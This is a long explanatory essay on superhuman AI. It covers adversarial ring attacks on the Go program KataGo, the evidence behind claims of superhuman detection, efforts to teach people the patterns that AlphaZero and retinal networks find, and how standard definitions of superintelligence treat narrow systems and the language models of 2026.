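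The new attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate it plays far above the best human level, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

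The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

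KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences in more depth:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for longer. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, though *Beyond the Board* gives only 27% at 65,536. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. A third found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
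- They put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but the final one won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained attacker, which had used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- They replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. A program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, still lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

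The defences made attacks harder and more expensive, and *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs significantly reduced the success of ring attacks, which had averaged about 70%. But none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested made the program safe from a new attacker. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a person could defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

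A system can have such a blind spot and still have a high win rate, because the win rate is an average over ordinary games. If rings decided one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every one of those games, its win rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who knows how to produce a ring can do so in almost every game. Ordinary use may not reveal the problem either. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

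Despite this blind spot, KataGo is still stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. In July 2026, it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who had a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying beforehand that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game but won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary, so the gap may be smaller than many people believed, although three games are few and Shin did not claim that he could win consistently. The best human therefore needs a head start against KataGo in ordinary play, while a weaker player who knew the ring attack could beat an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

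These experiments are weaker evidence about how often a medical system will fail, because an attacker in Go chooses the positions, whereas nobody normally arranges a patient's X-ray to deceive a network. Wang and colleagues also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But even in Go, which has clear rules, a limited choice of moves and programs far above human level, a gross error went unnoticed for years. Strong average results are therefore weak evidence that a medical system has no comparable errors, particularly for rare kinds of patient that its tests barely covered.

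### What to ask about a claim of superhuman detection

- Who were the people in the comparison, did they judge the same cases as the system, and had they practised the task?
- How well could someone predict the answer without the supposed pattern, from the hospital, the scanner, or the patient's age and sex? An AUC of 0.93 means much less if the name of the hospital gives 0.86.
- Where did the test patients come from? The answer should give a separate result for each place, with the number of positive cases, and say whether anyone adjusted the model to the new data.
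- How many patterns, models and outcomes did the researchers try before they arrived at this one? If the number is large or missing, the claim needs a replication on data that played no part in the choice.
- Did the researchers record predictions before the outcomes were known, in the kind of patient for whom doctors would use the system?
- Has anyone with the time and skill tried to make the system fail, and did they try again after its developers had fixed the first weakness?

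## Can people learn the patterns that machines find?

People may never be able to see a pattern that a machine finds, or they may see it once someone teaches them what to look for. To find out which, researchers have to work out what the system found, teach it to people and test them again. They have tried this with retinal photographs and chess, and professional Go players have in effect tried it on themselves.

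### Sex differences in the retina

Delavari and colleagues trained and tested their own network to tell male from female retinas, using 4,746 photographs. They left out diseased eyes so that the network couldn't rely on an eye disease that is more common in one sex.

They then examined the network with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network's output depends on. These tools can highlight the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, without showing which feature of it matters. So the researchers used the pictures only to come up with guesses, and listed 14 measurable ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ.

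Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine were significant again in another 400. Men's retinas had a greater total length of blood vessels, more branching points and more branches than women's. The vessels also covered more of the upper retina on the side nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The second test was a replication, which removes most differences that passed the first test by chance. Delavari and colleagues point out that the earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its findings may be due to chance.

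Four of the five differences concern the vessels and probably overlap, since longer vessels tend to have more branches. The study shows that the sexes differ in these features, which is enough for a person who wants to learn the task, but it doesn't prove that the network uses them.

Delavari and colleagues then briefly trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts to look for the differences. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a news item from the Vancouver institute involved, reports that both groups averaged 50% before training and about 66% afterwards. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no clear advantage, which suggests that they had been able to see the differences but had not been taught to look for them.

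The trained participants were still much less accurate than the model of Korot and colleagues, which was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes from an outside clinic. If the two sets of photographs were equally difficult, the participants were using about 15% of the information that the model used, compared with none before training.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning, and a search then follows promising moves further ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that much of what the network represents corresponds to concepts that human players already use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap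 through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers they searched. They represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number. The concept's score in a position is the weighted sum of that position's numbers.

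To find a concept without knowing in advance what it is, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for weights that give the preferred line the higher score at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers at step t of the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the numbers. Weights that are all zero would meet the condition as written, so the calculation needs a further requirement, such as a minimum gap between the scores. Suppose a layer's three numbers are 4, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 3 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would work, because they give scores of 4 and 1. If a concept is something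 to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many candidates, but most are familiar or useful in only one position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for the two filters the researchers applied.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. The student was a weaker copy of AlphaZero, saved earlier in its training. They trained it on some positions that illustrate a concept, then checked how often it chose AlphaZero's move in others. Students learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. To exclude concepts the student had already learned, the researchers kept only those for which it matched AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time before this training. That requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates,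 which does not mean those concepts were unteachable.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one layer, the numbers for AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human ones. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the human directions did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters. A "novel" concept in this sense fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some player may already have thought of it.

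### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the human test were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

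In one example position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack with a capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
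|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52 puzzles. That gain is about 2.3 standard errors if the puzzles are independent, but they came in groups that shared a player and a concept. The first grandmaster also accounted for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three gained only 6 puzzles out of 40, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

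The researchers also did not compare the grandmasters with a group that studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, although they had made this comparison for the AI student. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last round or from a general lesson that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves. But the scoring may have hidden some learning, since grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

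The players' comments show partial understanding. One player found none of AlphaZero's moves for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and could explain why AlphaZero's plans worked. For another concept, which involved giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards, which Schut and colleagues count as a failure to learn.

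The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's internal numbers contain ideas that strong players find unfamiliar but can follow once they see them. It is weak evidence about how well people learn such ideas. Been Kim, one of the researchers, thinks chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Scientists would hardly be satisfied with solving problems by a method they could not explain to colleagues.

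### Professional Go after AlphaGo

There is far more data from Go, though no controlled experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

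Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not found earlier in their records. Before the programs appeared, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

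Professionals could have improved by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line also improved, as did moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so memory helps little. Memorisation probably explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

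The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in the game since 2016 may have contributed. The index is also based on KataGo's evaluations, so if players copied a mistaken habit that such programs share, it would register as an improvement.

Go programs show players good moves and the chance of winning, but players have to work out the reasons themselves, which they can apparently do in part. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a similar situation in chess, where today's grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with programs, but often cannot fully understand how the best programs play.

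### A network that physicists can read

A recent study of dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, avoided the need to open up an opaque model. According to chip.pl's *Zaangażowali maszynę w badania, a ta odkryła nową fizyką w czwartym stanie* (2026), researchers tracked the particles in three dimensions and analysed their motion with a neural network they designed for the purpose. In ordinary mechanics, two particles push on each other equally and in opposite directions. The analysis confirmed that this symmetry fails between particles in the plasma, and helped describe how the forces behave.

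The network produces rules about forces as well as forecasts, so other physicists can test those rules in their own plasmas. But the researchers had to decide in advance what form an answer would take, which is harder when nobody knows what to look for, as with the retina before 2017.

### Patterns with no short description

Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* gives a reason to expect that teaching people these patterns will sometimes fail. Scientists summarize nature in short laws that people can remember and pass on, but some useful patterns may not have such laws. The blog gives the example of language, where engineers have built models that write fluently although nobody has written down simple laws for how language works.

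Thousands of weak cues that are useful only in combination would form a pattern of this kind. If the cues in the retina were all independent and as weak as vessel width in the earlier example, a person would have to combine about 270 of them to be right 66% of the time, and no brief training session could teach that. The participants in Vancouver reached 66% accuracy with five features, so at least part of the pattern must consist of much stronger cues that people can describe in a sentence.

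The rest of the gap between people and networks is harder to interpret. Ipek Oruç, one of the Vancouver researchers, takes it as a sign that more differences remain to be discovered, according to VCHRI. But people may also judge the known differences imprecisely, since the total length of all the vessels is hard to estimate by eye, or the network may be using many weak cues. A computer could help distinguish between these explanations by measuring the five known features exactly and combining them. If it matched the network, the gap would come from people's imprecise judgment of those features by eye. If it fell far short, and each newly discovered feature added less than the one before, the rest of what the network uses probably could not be described briefly.

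Whatever lets AI systems identify a patient's race from X-rays is a stronger candidate for such a pattern, because researchers have ruled out several simple explanations. The method used on AlphaZero might miss such a pattern, because it searches only for concepts that can be expressed as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and favours those that use few of them.

Teaching by example may sometimes work where description fails. Schut and colleagues admit that their chess concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they gave the grandmasters positions instead of definitions. But the four grandmasters were among the world's best players and had decades of practice at extracting ideas from positions.

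### Whether an unexplained prediction is knowledge

Scientists may still be able to use a pattern that cannot be taught, but they disagree about whether that would count as science. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. 72news.ru reports that he finds this unacceptable, because the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He hopes new tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, will break such solutions into pieces that people can follow.

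Other physicists care more about whether a result can be checked. In *AI's black box problem* (Physics World, July 2026), Malone interviewed David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel argues that people could check even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Malone notes that a model's design, training conditions and computing environment can all affect its results, so these checks may take more than data and code. But she concludes that science has always been about explanation as well as results.

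In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. A network with millions of parameters is probably essentially opaque, but the retinal work shows that people can still learn some of the pattern without following the network's calculation.

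Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that a network's opacity is a serious problem if its output is itself the evidence for a claim, but matters much less if the output only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means. Delavari and colleagues worked in the second way. Their case for the five differences rests on measurements of 500 photographs and would hold without the network.

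Insisting on an explanation can be dangerous because a convincing explanation can be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, gives two medical examples. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed likely to protect people after a heart attack, but patients who took them were more likely to die. Conversely, Asimov Press points out that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

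An unexplained prediction that has passed tests on new data should therefore count as knowledge, though limited to what to expect in conditions like those of the tests. *A new kind of science* criticizes AlphaFold for giving little insight into how proteins fold.

An explanation also helps people work out where a prediction will stop holding. For example, if they know that the area around the optic disc tends to be darker in men, they can check whether a new camera changes the brightness there. If they have only the network's score, they must collect new photographs from people whose sex is known and test the network again.

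## Do the standard definitions of superintelligence include narrow systems?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but it can do nothing else. Most standard definitions of superintelligence exclude such a system because they require it to outperform people in nearly all intellectual work. Some writers also use the word for systems that outperform people in a single field, usually with a qualifier such as "domain-specific".

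### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and still influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person in "all the intellectual activities" that people engage in. The word "all" rules out every narrow system and, read strictly, even a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity but one. The comparison is with individuals, so the machine need not outperform a university or a company.

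Good used the breadth of his definition in one step of an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design machines better than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. A chess engine could not start one, but a system that surpassed people only at designing AI systems could. Good's definition excludes that system, so it is stricter than his argument requires.

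### Bostrom's definition and its variants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now-standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), requires an intellect to outperform people by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" makes this a little looser than Good's definition, since a system may have a few weak areas. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, which requires outperforming the best current human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition specifies many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and would otherwise qualify.

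Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which Erler and Müller describe as systems that vastly surpass people in particular cognitive domains but are useless outside them. Their examples are the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Deep Blue is a doubtful case, because it beat Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½.

Modern chess engines such as Stockfish are far stronger, but some people argue that even they are not superintelligent at chess. In the online discussion *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one participant points to fortresses, defensive positions that the stronger side cannot break down. The participant also says that people can solve some composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves long because every move is forced, while the engine fails to find the solution among the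 alternatives. These examples show that Stockfish is imperfect, but a domain-specific superintelligence needs only a very large lead over the best humans. Stockfish has that lead in ordinary play, as KataGo does in Go despite its trouble with rings.

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
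- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that they can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, without necessarily being faster.

All three forms describe an intellect with broad abilities, so narrow systems can resemble them without meeting their definitions. AnomalyMatch is fast, the 950 Claude agents that searched protein clusters worked as a group, and the retinal network did something that ophthalmologists could not. But a speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, whereas AnomalyMatch only ranks images. Bostrom also requires a collective superintelligence to far outperform every existing system across many very general domains.

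The boundary between speed and quality is also unclear. A participant in another discussion, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, notes that a person can in principle do any computation by hand, so superior quality might amount to much greater speed. Poplin and colleagues' retinal network has 22 million parameters. A person who needed ten seconds for each multiplication would take about 30 working years to use every parameter just once. That person would get the network's prediction of the patient's sex without having noticed anything in the photograph.

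### Separate scales for performance and generality

Morris and colleagues avoid the need for a qualifier by rating performance and generality separately. Their performance scale has five levels for AI systems:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
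| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Levels of AGI" ranks systems by performance and divides each level into narrow and general systems. It classes AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower. It reserves the name "Artificial Superintelligence" for systems that are both superhuman and general, and lists none. A narrow system can therefore reach the top level without being a superintelligence. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but the paper puts calculators at level 0 because it does not count them as AI.

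Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on the others. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". They decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

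### A comparison with whole research fields

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and they rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name. They also use the strictest human comparison. To count as superhuman, a system must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

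AlphaFold fails this test mainly because it is too narrow. If 20,000 biologists each determined two protein structures a year in the laboratory, they would have 400,000 structures after ten years, whereas AlphaFold's published predictions cover more than 200 million proteins. The biologists could still do better on a single difficult protein, because they could measure its structure instead of predicting it. But even if AlphaFold did better on every protein, it would still handle only one kind of problem.

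Genewein and colleagues also consider a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks but does not surpass them. They think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, between human-level AGI and ASI as they define it. No person is an expert in everything, so such a system would outperform any person in nearly every field except their own.

Genewein and colleagues discuss, but do not adopt, one alternative definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would hardly improve its results. A modern chess engine probably meets this condition within chess, since even a grandmaster could rarely improve on its moves. The definition could be much stricter than their own, because people may be able to improve the results of AI systems that are already far more capable than any human organisation.

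### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both later worked on the paper by Genewein and colleagues, and Legg also worked on the one by Morris and colleagues, so these three papers' agreement that breadth matters is not independent.

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to a system's actions with observations and a reward. It could be a game of chess with a reward for winning, or a series of retinal photographs with a reward for each correct answer. The score of a system π is

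Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The score adds up how well the system does in all these environments, with more weight for simpler ones. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

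The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though a complicated polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that performance across many environments matters but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

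Narrow systems score very low on this measure. If the shortest description of chess took 4,000 bits, even perfect play would add no more than 2^(−4,000) to a system's score, a decimal with more than 1,200 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would gain a little in many simple environments where Deep Blue could do nothing useful. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas people would have to reprogram Deep Blue.

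The score has no threshold at which superintelligence begins. Its maximum belongs to AIXI, a theoretical system whose calculations no computer can carry out. Nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure program length. The human score is unknown, and Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would not score much higher than some learning programs.

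### A toy version with ten domains

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. It replaces the infinite set of environments with ten equally weighted domains, each scored from 0 to 100, with 50 as the level of the leading human experts. A specialist system scores 100 in one domain and 0 in the rest, while a generalist scores 50 in all ten.

specialist = (100 + 9 × 0)/10 = 10

generalist = (10 × 50)/10 = 50

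If the specialist's domain instead has a weight of 0.6 and the other nine share the remaining 0.4, the specialist's score is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The generalist still has 50, so the order reverses. The specialist scores higher whenever its domain has more than half the total weight. Against a generalist that scored 20 in every domain, more than a fifth would be enough.

Weighting every domain equally does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one domain. If the specialist's field were chess and an examiner split it into 11 domains, such as openings and endgames, there would be 20 domains in all. The specialist would score 100 in 11 of them and average 55 overall, again ahead of the generalist. Even people who accept a single scale of intelligence have to choose the weights, and some critics reject any such scale.

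An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A third system that scores 100 in seven domains and 10 in the other three averages 73, well above the expert level of 50. But human experts outperform it in three domains out of ten, so it would not meet Bostrom's requirement of exceeding them in "virtually all domains". Researchers describe abilities like these, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, as *jagged*.

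### Four systems compared

The table applies each definition to a chess engine, a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs, AlphaFold and the leading language models of 2026. Morris and colleagues classified Stockfish and AlphaFold under their own definition, and Genewein and colleagues ruled out AlphaFold under theirs. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Chess engine (Stockfish) | Retinal classifier | AlphaFold | Frontier language model, 2026 |
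|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, main definition | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Bostrom, domain-specific | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Does not fit, because the system is general |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, narrow | Narrow, arguably superhuman | Superhuman, narrow | General, probably Emerging |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low score | Very low score | Very low score | Unknown, probably higher than the others |

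The retinal classifier is hard to rate because people had never practised its task. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, and in 2017 nobody was known to have it. They also reason that a system with an ability no human has outperforms all humans by definition, which would make the classifier superhuman. People have since learned to do the task better than chance after brief training. The classifier is still more accurate, but nobody has tested people who have practised for years.

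Whether the classifier is a domain-specific superintelligence depends on whether answering one yes-or-no question counts as a cognitive domain. Chess and protein structure each contain many different problems. If predicting sex from a photograph of the retina is a domain, then so is reading barcodes, and a supermarket barcode scanner would also be a domain-specific superintelligence.

Language models are the hardest case because they are general and already far ahead of people at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as human-level AGI. They list weaknesses in continual learning (acquiring new knowledge and skills after training), very long tasks and robust planning. A model with any one of these weaknesses fails Good's definition. The phrase "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition permits a few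 exceptions, but these weaknesses are unlikely to be among them because people need to learn and plan in most kinds of work.

Calling a language model that proves theorems a domain-specific superintelligence would also be misleading. Erler and Müller use the term for systems that cannot work outside their domain, but this model can also draft a contract. It may be superhuman at mathematics, but its abilities are uneven across domains.

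The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that such a model might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard on a single problem. Alpöge and Claude produced it in about six weeks, after mathematicians had failed for more than a century and a half. But Claude had Alpöge's guidance, and nobody knows whether tens of thousands of experts could have proved the hypothesis by working on it together for ten years, because they never tried. Even a clear success would cover only one problem, and the definition requires a lead in virtually all domains.

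On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a model's rating depends heavily on the meaning of "most". A model might be Superhuman at 30% of tasks, Expert at 40%, Competent at 20% and Emerging at 10%. It performs at Expert level or better on 70% of tasks, so it would be Expert AGI if "most" meant more than half. It would be Competent AGI if "most" meant at least 90%, and only Emerging AGI if "most" meant at least 95%.

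Nobody has measured these shares for a real model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that systems from around 2024 were only Emerging AGI on Morris and colleagues' account. Genewein and colleagues equate human-level AGI with the Competent level and treat it as still to come, which implies that the models of 2026 are also Emerging. ChatGPT had the same rating in 2023, although it was far less capable than the 2026 models.

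A system's overall rating depends on its weaker areas. If "most" meant 95% of tasks, a model that was Superhuman at 94% and Emerging at the rest would still be rated Emerging AGI. Raising another 1% of tasks to Superhuman would make it an artificial superintelligence, even if its performance on the other 99% stayed the same.

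## Why do some say that superintelligence is already here, and others that the question is badly posed?

The leading language models of 2026 don't meet most definitions of superintelligence because they are weak in some areas. Some writers think these definitions give the weak areas too much importance, and that the models' strengths already make them superintelligent. Others doubt that anyone can rank such different systems on one scale, or think a system's power matters more than its intelligence.

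### Human-level reasoning at a computer's speed

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues that superintelligence already exists in a 2026 essay that Asia Times reprinted. His argument has four premises:

1. Before 2022, computers already had far better memory and far greater speed than people. People didn't call them intelligent because their abilities were so narrow.
2. Language models have added language, reasoning and pattern recognition at roughly human level.
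3. Together, these abilities allow AI to do mental work that no person can do, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes or being an expert in every complex subject at once.
4. AI is still worse than people at some tasks, but such gaps don't rule out high intelligence. Smith says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does, yet nobody doubts that people are intelligent.

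He concludes that AI is already superintelligent.

In one of Smith's examples, OpenAI's model GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory in a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo. GPT-5 proposed experiments and used the results to decide what to try next, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. A commentator Smith quotes says that a researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, whereas the system tested 6,000 in each round. At 25 a month, one round would take a person 20 years. GPT-5 could therefore outperform a biologist in this work even if its reasoning were no better.

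Smith's comparison with animals shows that a superintelligence could have some gaps in its abilities, but their size matters. People outdo chimpanzees at almost everything people care about, whereas the weaknesses of current models, such as trouble learning new skills after training, affect many kinds of work.

A gap in an AI system's abilities can also cancel much of its advantage elsewhere. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI can do 80 days of this work a hundred times faster, but people still have to do the other 20 days' work. The project now takes 20.8 days, which is about five times faster.

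The best reply to Smith is that people still set the goals and judge the results. His own essay quotes a summary of research at Google in which people chose the problems, checked every proof and decided what was new. Such superhuman results come from people and AI working together, so they don't show that the AI would do as well alone.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came after Smith's essay, weakens the point about judging results because software did most of the checking. The point about goals holds up better because Alpöge, by his own account, chose the direction of the work.

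A system can be just as intelligent when someone else chooses its problem, as an engineer can when a client chooses the project. But recognising which problems are worth solving is also a skill, and the proof is no evidence that Claude has it. Researchers could test this skill by collecting questions from models and mathematicians, then asking experts ten years later to rate what each question led to, without telling them its source.

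### Superintelligent in one field

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower claim. He told a summit in October 2026 that AI systems were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, according to NDTV. His evidence was that OpenAI's internal models had solved, after a few hours of work, several problems that had been open for decades. He called AI capabilities "spiky", much like "jagged", and said the systems could still lack common sense. He thought broad superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

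Turner's claim is easier to defend because it concerns one field, but it depends on whom the systems are compared with. A system can be far ahead of any single mathematician but have a much smaller lead over a team with the same budget. BusinessToday's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a report in The Guardian that OpenAI's work on another Millennium Prize Problem in September involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. That money would employ a hundred mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each.

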